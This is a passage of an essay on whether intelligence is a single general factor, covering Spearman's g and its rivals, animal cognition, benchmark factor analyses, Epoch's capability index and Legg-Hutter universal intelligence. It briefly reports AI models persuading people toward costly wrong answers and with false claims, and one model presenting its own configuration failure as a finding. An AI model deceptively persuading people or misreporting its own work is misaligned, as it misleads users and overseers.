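*AI is Not Normal Technology* calls Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction baseless and cites a 2025 experiment by Francesco Salvi and colleagues. In the experiment, people debated online with either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had some personal information about its opponent, it was more persuasive than the human debaters in 64 percent of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive. But the experiment doesn't test the prediction, because the human debaters were ordinary volunteers and people lose nothing by changing their minds about a political question.

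Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues came closer in the same year. Their subjects earned money for correct quiz answers while a persuader tried to steer them toward either the right answer or a wrong one. Anthropic's Claude was better at this than human persuaders who were paid for succeeding, even when steering subjects toward wrong answers that lost them money. The sums were small and the human persuaders had no special training, so a professional con artist might still have done better than Claude.

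A much larger 2025 study by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, which tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people, bears more directly on the returns to intelligence. Training models specifically to persuade increased their persuasiveness by up to 51 percent, and better instructions increased it by up to 27 percent. Making the models larger mattered less. The most effective approach was to pack the conversation with factual claims, some of which were false. This fits the limited-returns view fairly well, since the models gained more from good technique than from greater general ability. However, intelligence also helps in finding good techniques.

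### When a small edge is enough

In his 2017 paper *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Kaj Sotala drew on research on human experts to argue that expertise depends largely on two skills, recognizing patterns and simulating what will happen next. A machine could learn patterns from far more cases than any person will see, and could run longer and more detailed simulations. Sotala accepted that prediction has real limits, but he concluded that AI could still improve substantially on human thinking.

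Even a modest improvement can be decisive if it applies repeatedly. Someone who wins 54 percent of even-money bets will be ahead after 100 bets only about three times in four. After 1,000 bets, when luck matters less, the same person will be ahead about 99 times in 100. A company or army that made slightly better decisions than its rival every day would gain a similar advantage, provided it survived its early losses.

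Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet gives an example from chess. In 1999 Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people in a single game. They discussed their moves in an online forum and had the help of four strong players. Yudkowsky takes this to show that people combine their thinking so inefficiently that one somewhat better mind can defeat many slightly weaker ones. The example is weaker than it looks, because it was only one game and Kasparov later admitted that he had been reading his opponents' discussions.

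A small edge matters most against an opponent. A chess player only has to play better than their opponent, and a trader only has to be right slightly more often than the market. Treating disease isn't a contest of this kind, so a mind slightly better than the best doctors would cure slightly more patients, and it would still have to wait for trial results. The limited-returns view is therefore much more convincing about how quickly a superintelligence could cure cancer than about whether people could win a long contest against one.

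## Is there one general factor in human and animal ability?

Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, collected schoolchildren's marks in classics, French, English and other subjects, and tested how well the children could tell musical notes apart. Those who did well at one tended to do well at the rest, which we would not expect if mental abilities had nothing to do with one another.

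A *correlation* is a number between −1 and 1 that shows how closely two sets of scores are related. It is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they rise and fall exactly together. The children's marks in French and English had a correlation of 0.67. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one score that the other accounts for, so French marks accounted for about 45 percent of the variation in English marks.

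Psychologists have found positive correlations among almost all mental tests. Spearman explained this by proposing that every test draws on both a single general ability, which he called *g* and pictured as a kind of mental energy, and an ability specific to that test.

### How factor analysis extracts g

Spearman also invented *factor analysis*, a method for working out how much of the variation in a set of tests one hidden quantity could explain. A test's *loading* is its correlation with that quantity. If g is the only thing two tests have in common, their correlation is the product of their loadings. Suppose vocabulary has a loading of 0.8, arithmetic 0.7 and memory 0.6. Vocabulary and arithmetic should then correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, vocabulary and memory at 0.48, and arithmetic and memory at 0.42.

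In practice psychologists start with the correlations between tests and work backwards to g's share of each one. Multiplying vocabulary's correlations with arithmetic and memory, then dividing by the correlation between arithmetic and memory, gives 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64. This is the square of 0.8, vocabulary's correlation with g, so g accounts for 64 percent of the variation in vocabulary. The same method gives 49 percent for arithmetic and 36 percent for memory. The average is about half, within the usual range of 40 to 60 percent reported by Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021) in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*.

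Three tests are too few to check Spearman's explanation, because some set of loadings will fit most sets of three positive correlations. A fourth test makes a check possible. If its loading is 0.5, its correlations with the other three should be 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30. There are three ways to divide the four tests into two pairs, and each time, multiplying the correlation within one pair by the correlation within the other should give 0.168.

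Spearman's own data passed this sort of check, but larger collections of tests did not. Two verbal tests, for example, usually correlate more strongly with each other than they would if g were the only factor they shared. Many psychologists now put g at the top of a hierarchy, with broad abilities such as verbal and spatial ability below it and individual tests at the bottom. Conway and colleagues add that g predicts school results, job performance, income and how long people live.

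### Thomson's ten thousand small processes

In 1916 the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson used dice to show that tests can correlate in this way with no general ability behind them. In the later version of his model, the mind has a huge number of small, independent processes, which he called bonds, and each test draws on a random selection of them.

Suppose there are 10,000 such processes, all equally important, and a person's score on a test is the sum of their strengths in the processes it uses. Vocabulary uses 64 percent of the processes, or 6,400, and arithmetic uses 49 percent, or 4,900. Because each test's processes are selected at random, arithmetic should use about 49 percent of vocabulary's 6,400, so the two tests share about 3,136. Their correlation is the number they share divided by the square root of 6,400 × 4,900, or 3,136 / 5,600 = 0.56. If memory uses 36 percent of the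 processes, the same calculation gives 0.48 with vocabulary and 0.42 with arithmetic. These are the same correlations that Spearman's g produced, and a fourth test would pass the pairing check too. Yet two people could get the same high score by being strong in largely different processes.

Defenders of g have a good answer, which is that the sum of all 10,000 processes behaves just like g. It has a correlation of 0.8 with vocabulary, 0.7 with arithmetic and 0.6 with memory. Cyril Burt made a similar point in 1940, when he wrote that "a bushel of wheat is still a bushel" even if someone insists on counting the grains. Deary, Cox and Ritchie, in *Getting Spearman off the Skyhook* (2016), agree with Burt that Thomson may only have restated Spearman's theory. Tredoux, in *A Gaggle of g's* (2025), objects that Thomson's model replaces one g with thousands of little ones, because it assumes that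 any process can help with any test.

Thomson thought this missed the point and insisted that the causes of test scores were "an inextricable tangle". He may have been less sure at other times. In his obituary of Spearman he wrote that there was probably a general factor of intelligence, but Tredoux notes that Thomson dropped similar concessions from the last edition of his textbook.

If g were one thing, such as the speed of nerve signals, scientists might be able to make people more intelligent by finding it in the brain and improving it. If g is the total of 10,000 independent things, improving any one of them would make almost no difference to intelligence.

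Hans Eysenck and Arthur Jensen raised more specific objections to Thomson's model, which van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues summarize in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006). Some very narrow tests load highly on g, though a narrow test should use few processes. Repeating digits forwards correlates only modestly with repeating them backwards, while some tests that look unrelated correlate highly. Brain damage sometimes destroys one specific ability, when the model implies it should weaken many at once.

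### A factor from random numbers

The statistician Cosma Shalizi thinks factor analysis cannot reveal what causes correlations. If every correlation in a set of tests is positive, every test has a positive loading on the leading factor. Shalizi (2007) points out in *g, a Statistical Myth* that this is algebra, not a discovery about the mind. To show how large such a factor can be, he generated random positive correlations between five imaginary tests a thousand times. On average, a single factor described 47 percent of the variation.

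Shalizi also built a version of Thomson's model with 11 tests and 2,766 independent abilities, only three of which contributed to every test. Among 1,000 simulated people, a single factor described 48 percent of the variation in scores, and the results passed a standard test of whether one factor was enough. He acknowledges that 48 percent was unusually high. When he repeated the simulation a thousand times with new selections of abilities, the average was 29 percent.

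Shalizi doesn't think that g being partly genetic is evidence that g is real. Height and the level of fat in the blood are both partly genetic, so their sum is too, but nobody would call that sum a real trait.

The algebra explains why a general factor appears once the correlations are positive, but not why they are positive. Part of Shalizi's answer is that psychologists only accept a new intelligence test if it correlates highly with the old ones. This probably strengthens the pattern, but it can't fully explain it, because Spearman found the same pattern in ordinary school marks before there were any standard intelligence tests. The rest of Shalizi's answer, which is close to Thomson's, is that the mind has many specialized parts and almost any worthwhile task uses a lot of them.

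Shalizi grants that his simulated g is too tidy, since results from real intelligence tests fail the one-factor test that his simulation passed. He doesn't claim to have shown that there is no general ability. He argues that factor analysis is no evidence for one, just as a stopped watch is no evidence of the time even when it happens to be right.

### Abilities that help one another grow

Van der Maas and colleagues suggest that abilities correlate because each helps the others to develop, an idea they call *mutualism*. They compare the mind to a lake. Some lakes might do better than others on every measure, from water quality to the variety of fish, because clean water helps plants and plants help fish. No single "lake factor" is needed to explain this. Similarly, a child with a better memory can learn better strategies, and better strategies make memory more efficient.

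In their model, each ability grows quickly at first and then levels off at its own natural limit plus a small fraction of the combined levels of all the other abilities. One simulation has 16 abilities with an average limit of 3 and a fraction of 5 percent. An average person's abilities each settle at 12, because the other fifteen then total 180, and 5 percent of that adds 9 to the limit of 3.

If a child's limit for memory is one point above average and all the other limits are average, memory ends up about 1.14 points higher than usual, and each of the other fifteen abilities about 0.19 points higher. These side effects are small, but every ability gets them from fifteen others. When van der Maas and colleagues gave 1,000 simulated people limits that were independent of one another, the final abilities still had correlations of about 0.5, and a single factor fitted them well. The result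 was much the same when a few abilities hindered one another.

Mutualism would also explain why tests of babies predict adult intelligence so poorly, since in the model abilities start out unrelated and become correlated only as they develop. If verbal abilities help one another more than they help spatial ones, the model produces broad abilities with g above them, as in real tests. If groups of abilities hardly helped one another, the result would look like Gardner's separate intelligences.

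### Attention as a bottleneck

In 2016 Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed *process overlap theory*. Like Thomson, they think test scores correlate because the tests use some of the same processes, but they also suggest what those processes are. Many kinds of test require control of attention, such as keeping a goal in mind or ignoring distractions. Verbal tests also need verbal processes, and spatial tests need spatial ones. No single process is necessary for every question on every test.

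In this theory, strength in one area can't make up for weakness in another. Someone with a 90 percent chance of handling the spatial part of a puzzle but only a 50 percent chance of staying focused will solve about 45 percent of such puzzles. Perfect spatial skills would raise that only to 50 percent. Poor control of attention therefore lowers scores on tests of every kind. If Kovacs and Conway are right, g is a result of how people do on tests rather than the cause, much as a cost-of-living index summarizes prices without causing them.

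The theory's weak point is its account of attention. Conway and colleagues admit that the original version didn't specify which attention processes were involved or how they were related. Deary and colleagues add that tests of working memory and attention measure almost the same thing as g, so using working memory and attention to explain g may only give it another name.

Deary and colleagues prefer to look for causes in the brain. In older people, several measurements of the brain's condition together account for about 20 percent of the variation in g. Deary and colleagues also studied a group of Scots born in 1936 and found that the size of the space inside the skull and genetic variants linked to education both seemed to affect a general ability, as well as some specific abilities. They suggest that g could be a single ability at the level of the mind even if many unrelated brain features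 contribute to it.

These results are evidence of shared causes, but not of a single cause. Deary and colleagues agree that nobody can yet choose between Spearman's theory and Thomson's on statistical or biological grounds. Tredoux's more recent defence of Spearman doesn't change this, since it relies mainly on arguing that Thomson's bonds were general abilities all along. Experiments would help more than another analysis of the same correlations. If mutualism is right, for example, improving one ability in childhood should gradually improve others.

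### Mice, birds and apes

Researchers have also looked for a general factor in other animals. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart and colleagues, 2017) concluded that the results for rodents and primates were consistent with general intelligence, but that researchers still had to show that the factor was more than a statistical pattern, especially in primates.

Some of the best evidence for a general factor comes from mice. According to *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, mice that did well on one of five learning tasks tended to do well on the others, and one factor accounted for 38 to 43 percent of the variation. Most bird species tested so far gave similar results, though the results for song sparrows required two factors.

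Percentages like these can mislead when there are only a few tests, because with this method the leading component of any three tests accounts for at least a third of the variation, even if the tests are unrelated. *General cognitive performance declines with female age* reports three tests on 38 wild pied babblers. The leading component accounted for 59.5 percent of the variation, although only one pair of tests had a correlation as high as 0.65. The other two correlations were 0.29 and 0.14, which could easily be chance with so few birds.

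Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals*, avoided this problem by looking at the correlations themselves. The 555 correlations they collected averaged 0.185, which they considered relatively weak support for general intelligence in animals. At that size, one test accounts for only about 3 percent of the variation in another. If every test had the same loading, g would account for 18.5 percent of the variation in each, less than half its usual share in people.

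Poor measurement may explain part of the difference. A frightened or well-fed animal may fail a task it could solve on another day. Cauchoix, Chow and colleagues, in *The repeatability of cognitive performance* (2018), found that the average repeatability of animals' scores was between 0.15 and 0.28, where 1 would mean that the differences between individuals were perfectly consistent. If two tests each have a repeatability of 0.28, the expected correlation between them is at most about 0.28, even if they measure the same ability. So there could be a strong general factor despite Poirier and colleagues' low average correlation, or there could be none. *Great ape cognition is structured by stable cognitive abilities* describes the same difficulty in research on apes, where low correlations might reflect separate abilities or imprecise tests.

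Each of these studies compares animals within a single species. A scale that included mice, apes and people would depend on whether *species* that are good at one thing are also good at others. In 2011 Simon Reader and colleagues gathered reports of tool use, innovation, deception, learning from others and foraging for hidden food in 62 primate species. Species that did more of one tended to do more of the rest, which suggests that something like a general factor exists across primates.

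Direct tests have been less favourable to a general factor. In *A Modular Mind*, long-tailed macaques and olive baboons attempted the same range of tasks. The differences between the two species depended on the kind of task, and a general factor could not explain them. This doesn't necessarily contradict Reader and colleagues, because macaques and baboons are fairly close relatives. Two species with similar overall ability would differ mainly in their specialities, even if a general factor separated both from lemurs.

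### Why g is not what the gradient view needs

*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* points out that g describes a population and doesn't measure how general any one mind is. If everyone could score 100 points more on every mental test, people would be far more capable, but the correlations between tests, and therefore g, would stay the same. If everyone instead became an exact copy of one brilliant person, scores would differ only by chance, so the correlations and g would disappear, even though everyone could still learn anything that person could.

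Mixing populations can even create a general factor. Suppose two abilities are uncorrelated among mice and also among people, but the average person is four within-species standard deviations above the average mouse on both. In a group of half mice and half people, the correlation between the abilities would be 0.8. A general factor can therefore be strong across species even if it is absent within each one. It can also be strong within each species but weak across them, if one species is better at some tasks and the other is better at others.

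A strong g among people doesn't show that there is a scale running from mice to people to machines, and proving that g is a statistical accident wouldn't refute such a scale. *Binet's Error* makes a similar distinction in child development, where the mechanisms that make children more intelligent as they grow may not be the ones that make some children more intelligent than others of the same age.

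Yudkowsky accepts that g is beside the point, because he wants to know what separates humans from chimpanzees, not one human from another. He compares this to trying to build the first flying machine. The builder should ask how birds stay in the air, and would have little use for knowing whether pigeons have a "Fly-Q" that predicts which fly fastest. Humans have landed probes on Mars and proved Fermat's Last Theorem, and chimpanzees can do nothing comparable. Yudkowsky thinks this is much stronger evidence of general intelligence than any correlation between test scores. He still counts g as weak evidence, because without general intelligence there would probably be no IQ either.

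Yudkowsky is right that the comparison with chimpanzees is more relevant, but it involves only two species. Spacecraft and number theory aren't independent successes, because both depend on language, writing and centuries of accumulated knowledge. Macphail thought language alone explained human superiority. Yudkowsky believes a set of factors made the difference, and language could be one of them, so he can accept that these successes depend on it. Either way, the comparison, like Vinge's example of the dog, is evidence about minds below the human level, not above it.

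g offers somewhat more evidence against the many-dimensions view. If being better at one thing usually made a brain worse at others, as Kelly's argument about trade-offs might suggest, we would expect some negative correlations between tests. They are almost always positive. However, families that spend more on housing also tend to spend more on cars, even though no family can spend the same pound twice, because some families are richer than others. Brains might face equally strict trade-offs while people differ in genes, health and schooling that affect everything they do. What g does suggest is that people differ in something like overall resources, and that some changes to a brain would improve most of its abilities together.

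Whether g is one thing or many makes little difference to this conclusion. If Spearman was right, someone with more of a single ability would do better at nearly everything. If Thomson was right, the same improvement might require changes to thousands of processes, which would be harder but not impossible. In van der Maas and colleagues' model, raising every limit by 10 percent raises every ability by 10 percent. None of these models has a ceiling at the human level, but they weren't designed to find one, and the test scores they explain all fall within the human range.

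## Is there one general factor in AI systems?

Researchers can look for a general factor in AI by treating models as test-takers and *benchmarks* as tests. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with an agreed way of marking. If models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the rest, factor analysis will find a general factor, as it does in schoolchildren's marks. Many public leaderboards treat benchmarks as measures of unrelated abilities, an assumption that *AI Cartography* (2026) calls naive.

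### From three factors to one

Burnell and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three factors in the scores of 29 language models. They interpreted these as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling, which is how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling. Such correlations may reflect a more general factor, as those between verbal and spatial ability do in people. Comprehension also correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of a model's size, so size accounted for about half of the variation in comprehension.

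Ilić and Gignac (2024) studied a much larger sample, 591 models. They found a factor on which every benchmark loaded heavily, which they named artificial general ability, and a narrower one for reading, writing and specialist knowledge. Model size accounted for only 25 percent of the variation in the general factor.

Later studies have mostly found a single strong factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports one that accounts for 75 percent of the variation among 156 models on ten popular benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90 percent for 19 models on five benchmarks. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested 83 models on creative tasks in six domains and found a factor that accounts for 81.5 percent of the variation. In 1,000 same-sized tables of random numbers, the leading component accounted for more than about 25 percent only one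 time in twenty, so the small number of tests does not explain the result.

These figures are well above the 40 to 60 percent usual in people, but there are exceptions. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* found a correlation of only 0.04 between short programming problems and a test of difficult general knowledge. This may mean little, since some of the paper's correlations come from as few as five models. *AGC-Bench* checked whether its creativity factor was just general capability and reports that it was not. If that is right, creativity is at least partly a second dimension.

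### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines dozens of benchmarks into one number for each model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method. A simple average would not work, because few models have been tested on every benchmark. New models get nearly full marks on old benchmarks, and nobody tests old models on the newest ones.

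Schools have a similar problem when pupils sit different exams, and *item response theory* was invented to solve it. In the version that Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. WeirdML, which asks models to write machine learning programs for unusual data, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles created by François Chollet, both have a difficulty of 145.4. A model with a capability of 140 should score 39 percent on WeirdML and 25 percent on ARC-AGI. At 150 it should score 59 and 72 percent. ARC-AGI has the steeper slope, so it separates models near its own level better, but it says less about models far above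 or below.

Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best fit the known scores. If several models do well on one benchmark and badly on another, the second must be harder, and a new model that does well on it gets a high capability estimate even if it wasn't tested on the first. The method doesn't use a model's age or the computing power behind it. Epoch AI then sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

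The index has no maximum, as Epoch AI notes in its FAQ, but this follows from the formula and isn't evidence that capability itself has no limit. The distances between scores are also partly a matter of choice, as they were for Hutter's chess program. If someone replaced every capability and difficulty x with 2^(x/10) and rewrote the formula to match, the new formula would predict the same benchmark scores, but GPT-5 would have four times the capability of Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of being 20 points ahead. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ for this reason, and it is safest to treat the index as a ranking.

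### What remains after general capability

In 2025 Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examined what was left in the scores after removing this general dimension. The general dimension was the leading component and accounted for about half the variation, and its largest weights were all positive and similar in size. Half is less than the other studies found, probably because Epoch AI used a larger and more varied set of benchmarks. It may still be too high, since many models had not taken every benchmark and Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates from similar models.

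Only one other component stood out from random noise, and only narrowly. It had positive weights for *agentic* tasks, in which a model carries out a series of actions, such as using a computer to do office work, and negative weights for understanding video and for very hard mathematics. The analyst struggled to name this combination until a colleague said, "it's Claude". The five models that scored highest on the component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

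Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect. Epoch AI takes this as weak evidence about why the general dimension exists. In what it calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, which rise together only because customers want all of them and companies work on each. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

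### How a factor could arise without a common ability

The simplest explanation for the general factor is that some companies spend more on their models than others. A company with more computing power and data can make its model better at chemistry, French and programming at the same time, even if progress in one doesn't help the others. Richer families similarly spend more on both housing and cars. Model size explained only a quarter of Ilić and Gignac's general factor, but size is a poor measure of a company's investment in a model because it leaves out the quality of the data and much of the later training.

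Models also learn from much the same text. A model trained on more of the internet has trained on more law, medicine and computer code, so its scores in these subjects would rise together even if it learned each one separately.

Companies can also prepare their models for the tests. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) compares this to coaching a high-school student for the SAT, an American college entrance exam. A company that does this for one well-known benchmark probably does it for many, which would strengthen the correlations between benchmark scores without making the models better at anything else.

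The choice of benchmarks also matters, because most consist of tasks that a computer can present and mark, which leaves out many of the things models might be unevenly good at. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats the strong factor it found partly as a criticism of current testing, since the factor suggests that many benchmarks measure the same thing. The paper proposes adding tests of more basic mental abilities.

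Finally, the studies compare models from different years. Epoch AI warns that this raises correlations, because models separated by several years differ on almost any task. Suppose a model's score on each benchmark is its general capability plus a separate skill at that benchmark. If general capability has a standard deviation of 10 points and each skill has one of 5, any two benchmarks will have a correlation of 0.8. Among the best current models, the standard deviation of general capability might be just 2.5 points. If the separate skills vary as much as before, the correlation falls to 0.2. A general factor can therefore explain most of the variation among models from different years but little of the variation among the best current ones.

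None of this rules out a common ability. Epoch AI notes that early language models were trained only to predict ordinary text from the web, yet they beat specialized programs at many language tasks. That is hard to explain if every skill needs separate work. Companies' heavy spending on training material for particular industries suggests that skills do need separate work, though such training might also improve unrelated skills. Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that they have not been trained on, but outsiders rarely know what was in a model's training data.

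The difference between the two worlds affects forecasts more than it affects whether superintelligence is possible. In a contingent world, machines could still surpass people at one task after another, but companies would have to pay for each improvement separately, and progress would slow if investment slowed.

### Jagged profiles

A strong general factor is compatible with the jagged profiles that Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect from strange intelligence. Suppose three models score 80, 85 and 90 in mathematics and 10, 15 and 20 at learning a board game. The correlation between the two tests is perfect, yet every model is far better at mathematics. If all models share the same strengths and weaknesses, factor analysis won't show that their profiles are jagged by human standards.

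There is plenty of evidence of this kind of jaggedness. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) reported that models struggled to learn from experience in a benchmark based on a complex board game. The Remote Labor Index tests AI on freelance projects such as architectural drawings and video animation, and human judges decide whether a paying client would accept the work. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best system completed 2.5 percent of the projects acceptably when the index began, and that Claude Fable 5 later completed 15.8 percent. This is fast progress, but human professionals had completed every project acceptably.

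Profiles are also jagged if models rank differently on different tasks, which is a real exception to the single factor. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an overall index of 166, compared with 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. In software engineering alone, Fable led 167 to 164. The reversal is small. On a benchmark like WeirdML, three points would raise an expected score from 50 percent to about 56 percent.

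The next versions had larger reversals. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, tested models on 206 professional tasks in eleven fields, from chip design to law. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, but they judged it bad at software engineering. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes a model that solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wants. His evidence is less systematic because it includes users' reports as well as benchmarks, but most benchmarks state the task so clearly that they could easily miss this weakness.

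Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, finds that the gaps in the best models' abilities have become harder to describe, because they are no longer mainly simple errors or made-up facts. He defines artificial general intelligence as an AI that is as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, and he calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" one. But he thinks it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

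### Two models with the same index score

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own work, with tasks such as planning a research project, designing a graphic and drafting a short article. Its staff marked the results by hand against the standard they expect of employees. A score of 100 percent means Epoch AI would be happy to let the model take over the task.

Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the October 2026 round covered six models and 11 tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first place, meeting 65 percent of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues stress that this is still a failure, because a manager would have rejected or revised every piece of work. For example, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set their word limit so low that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures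 as an important finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1, asked to design a chart in Epoch AI's style, included far too much information.

By the next round, in November, both companies had released new versions. Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on the index (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Fable averaged 82 percent and Astra 65 percent on Epoch AI's own work. None of the six models in the round met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

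If the two rounds are comparable, GPT-6.2 Astra did no better at this work than GPT-6 Astra had a few weeks earlier, despite a clearly higher index score. Fable did better than both. A possible reason is that many of Epoch AI's tasks require a model to gather information and use tools over a series of steps, and in the 2025 analysis Claude models did better at this kind of work than their general capability would suggest.

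However, this is a small set of tasks from one organization, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The complete failure to meet the employee standard is also less striking than it sounds, because if researchers remove tasks once a model can do them, only tasks that models fail will remain. Hong and colleagues had dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that job.

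### A score for each ability

Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, tried to measure progress in a way that shows an AI's strengths and weaknesses. They define artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They test for it by scoring an AI on ten broad abilities, each worth 10 percent, from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a leading version of the hierarchy with g at the top.

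| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The total score more than doubled in two years, but the individual scores show that GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and, like GPT-4, still could not store anything it learned from one session to the next. A single index would hide this lack of progress in memory.

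The total score is less informative than the ten separate scores. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, points out that under equal weights a system could earn nine points for speed while having no long-term memory, and asks whether anyone would call it generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) replaces the simple average with rules that lower the total when the scores are uneven. The geometric mean, one such rule, multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the total zero. A milder rule averages the square roots of the scores and squares the result, which would give GPT-5 about 49 percent. The paper averages over a range of rules and gets 24 percent. GPT-5's ten scores can therefore give a total of 57, 49, 24 or 0 percent, depending on how much a weakness in one ability should count against strength in another.

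### Predicting performance on a new task

Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73 between the rankings. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.68 means that the better of two models on one benchmark will also be better on a benchmark of a different kind about three times in four, compared with half the time by chance. An index built from many benchmarks should predict somewhat better than any one of them, because the quirks of individual benchmarks tend to cancel out.

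The odds depend heavily on how far apart the models are on the index. A model 30 points ahead will almost certainly do better on an unfamiliar task that both can attempt. With a gap of two or three points, a model's particular strengths can easily matter more than the gap, as they did in software engineering.

Predicting how well a model will do is harder than predicting which model will do better. In Epoch AI's formula, the expected score depends on the task's difficulty and slope as well as the model's capability, and nobody knows a new task's difficulty or slope until some models have tried it. A capability of 174 implies a score of about 91 percent on WeirdML, but it did not show whether Fable 5.2 could do an Epoch employee's job. The index also can't be used to predict how a person would do, because Epoch AI fits it only to AI models, and tasks that are hard for them are sometimes easy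 for people.

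## Can intelligence be measured without taking humans as the standard?

An IQ score compares a person with other people, and Epoch AI's index compares AI models with other AI models. To find out how close people are to the best possible mind, we would need a scale that applies to people, machines and octopuses, and whose maximum doesn't depend on who has taken the test so far. Legg and Hutter proposed one in 2007.

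### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter wanted to turn their definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a number. They reduced every situation to the same exchange. The agent does something, the environment sends back an observation and a reward, and this repeats. In a chess environment, for example, the observation would be the opponent's move, and the reward would come at the end of a won game. An agent's *universal intelligence* is

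Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E.

The agent, π, is the rule that chooses each action based on everything the agent has seen so far. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. Σ means adding up the results, and Υ (capital upsilon) is the total.

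An environment whose shortest program has ten digits therefore has a weight of 1/1,024, and each further digit halves the weight. The weights must be unequal because the no free lunch theorem implies that agents would tie if every environment counted equally. Legg and Hutter chose these weights as a version of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. They also required that no program be the beginning of a longer one, just as no telephone number is the beginning of another. This keeps the total weight from exceeding 1, so no agent can score more than 1.

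Suppose two environments each allow 100 presses of two buttons. In the first, each press of the left button gives a reward of 0.01. In the second, the right button gives that reward instead. Their programs are about equally long, so the environments have about the same weight. An agent that always presses left scores 1 in the first and 0 in the second. One that presses at random scores about 0.5 in each. One that starts with the right button, and switches for good if the first press gives no reward, scores 0.99 and 1. Its total is nearly twice that of either of the others, so the agent that learns scores higher even though the formula has no term for learning.

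The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had described several years earlier. It begins with every program that could be running its environment and gives shorter ones more weight, using the same rule as the formula. Whenever it observes something, it discards the programs that would have produced something else. It then works out which plan would earn the most reward on average across the remaining programs, takes the first step of that plan, and repeats the process with its next observation.

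No computer can run AIXI exactly, because some of the programs it has to evaluate run forever without producing anything, and Turing proved that no machine can always identify which ones. But computers can run rough approximations. One by Joel Veness and colleagues learned to play noughts and crosses, a simplified form of poker and a version of Pac-Man without being given the rules. Legg and Veness later estimated the universal intelligence of several learning programs, but not of people, by testing them in many randomly generated environments.

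### Scales that end and scales that don't

Universal intelligence has an upper limit of 1, but it is less clear how much this matters. Hutter approached the question through games. In noughts and crosses there is a real limit, perfect play, which programs easily reach by playing against themselves.

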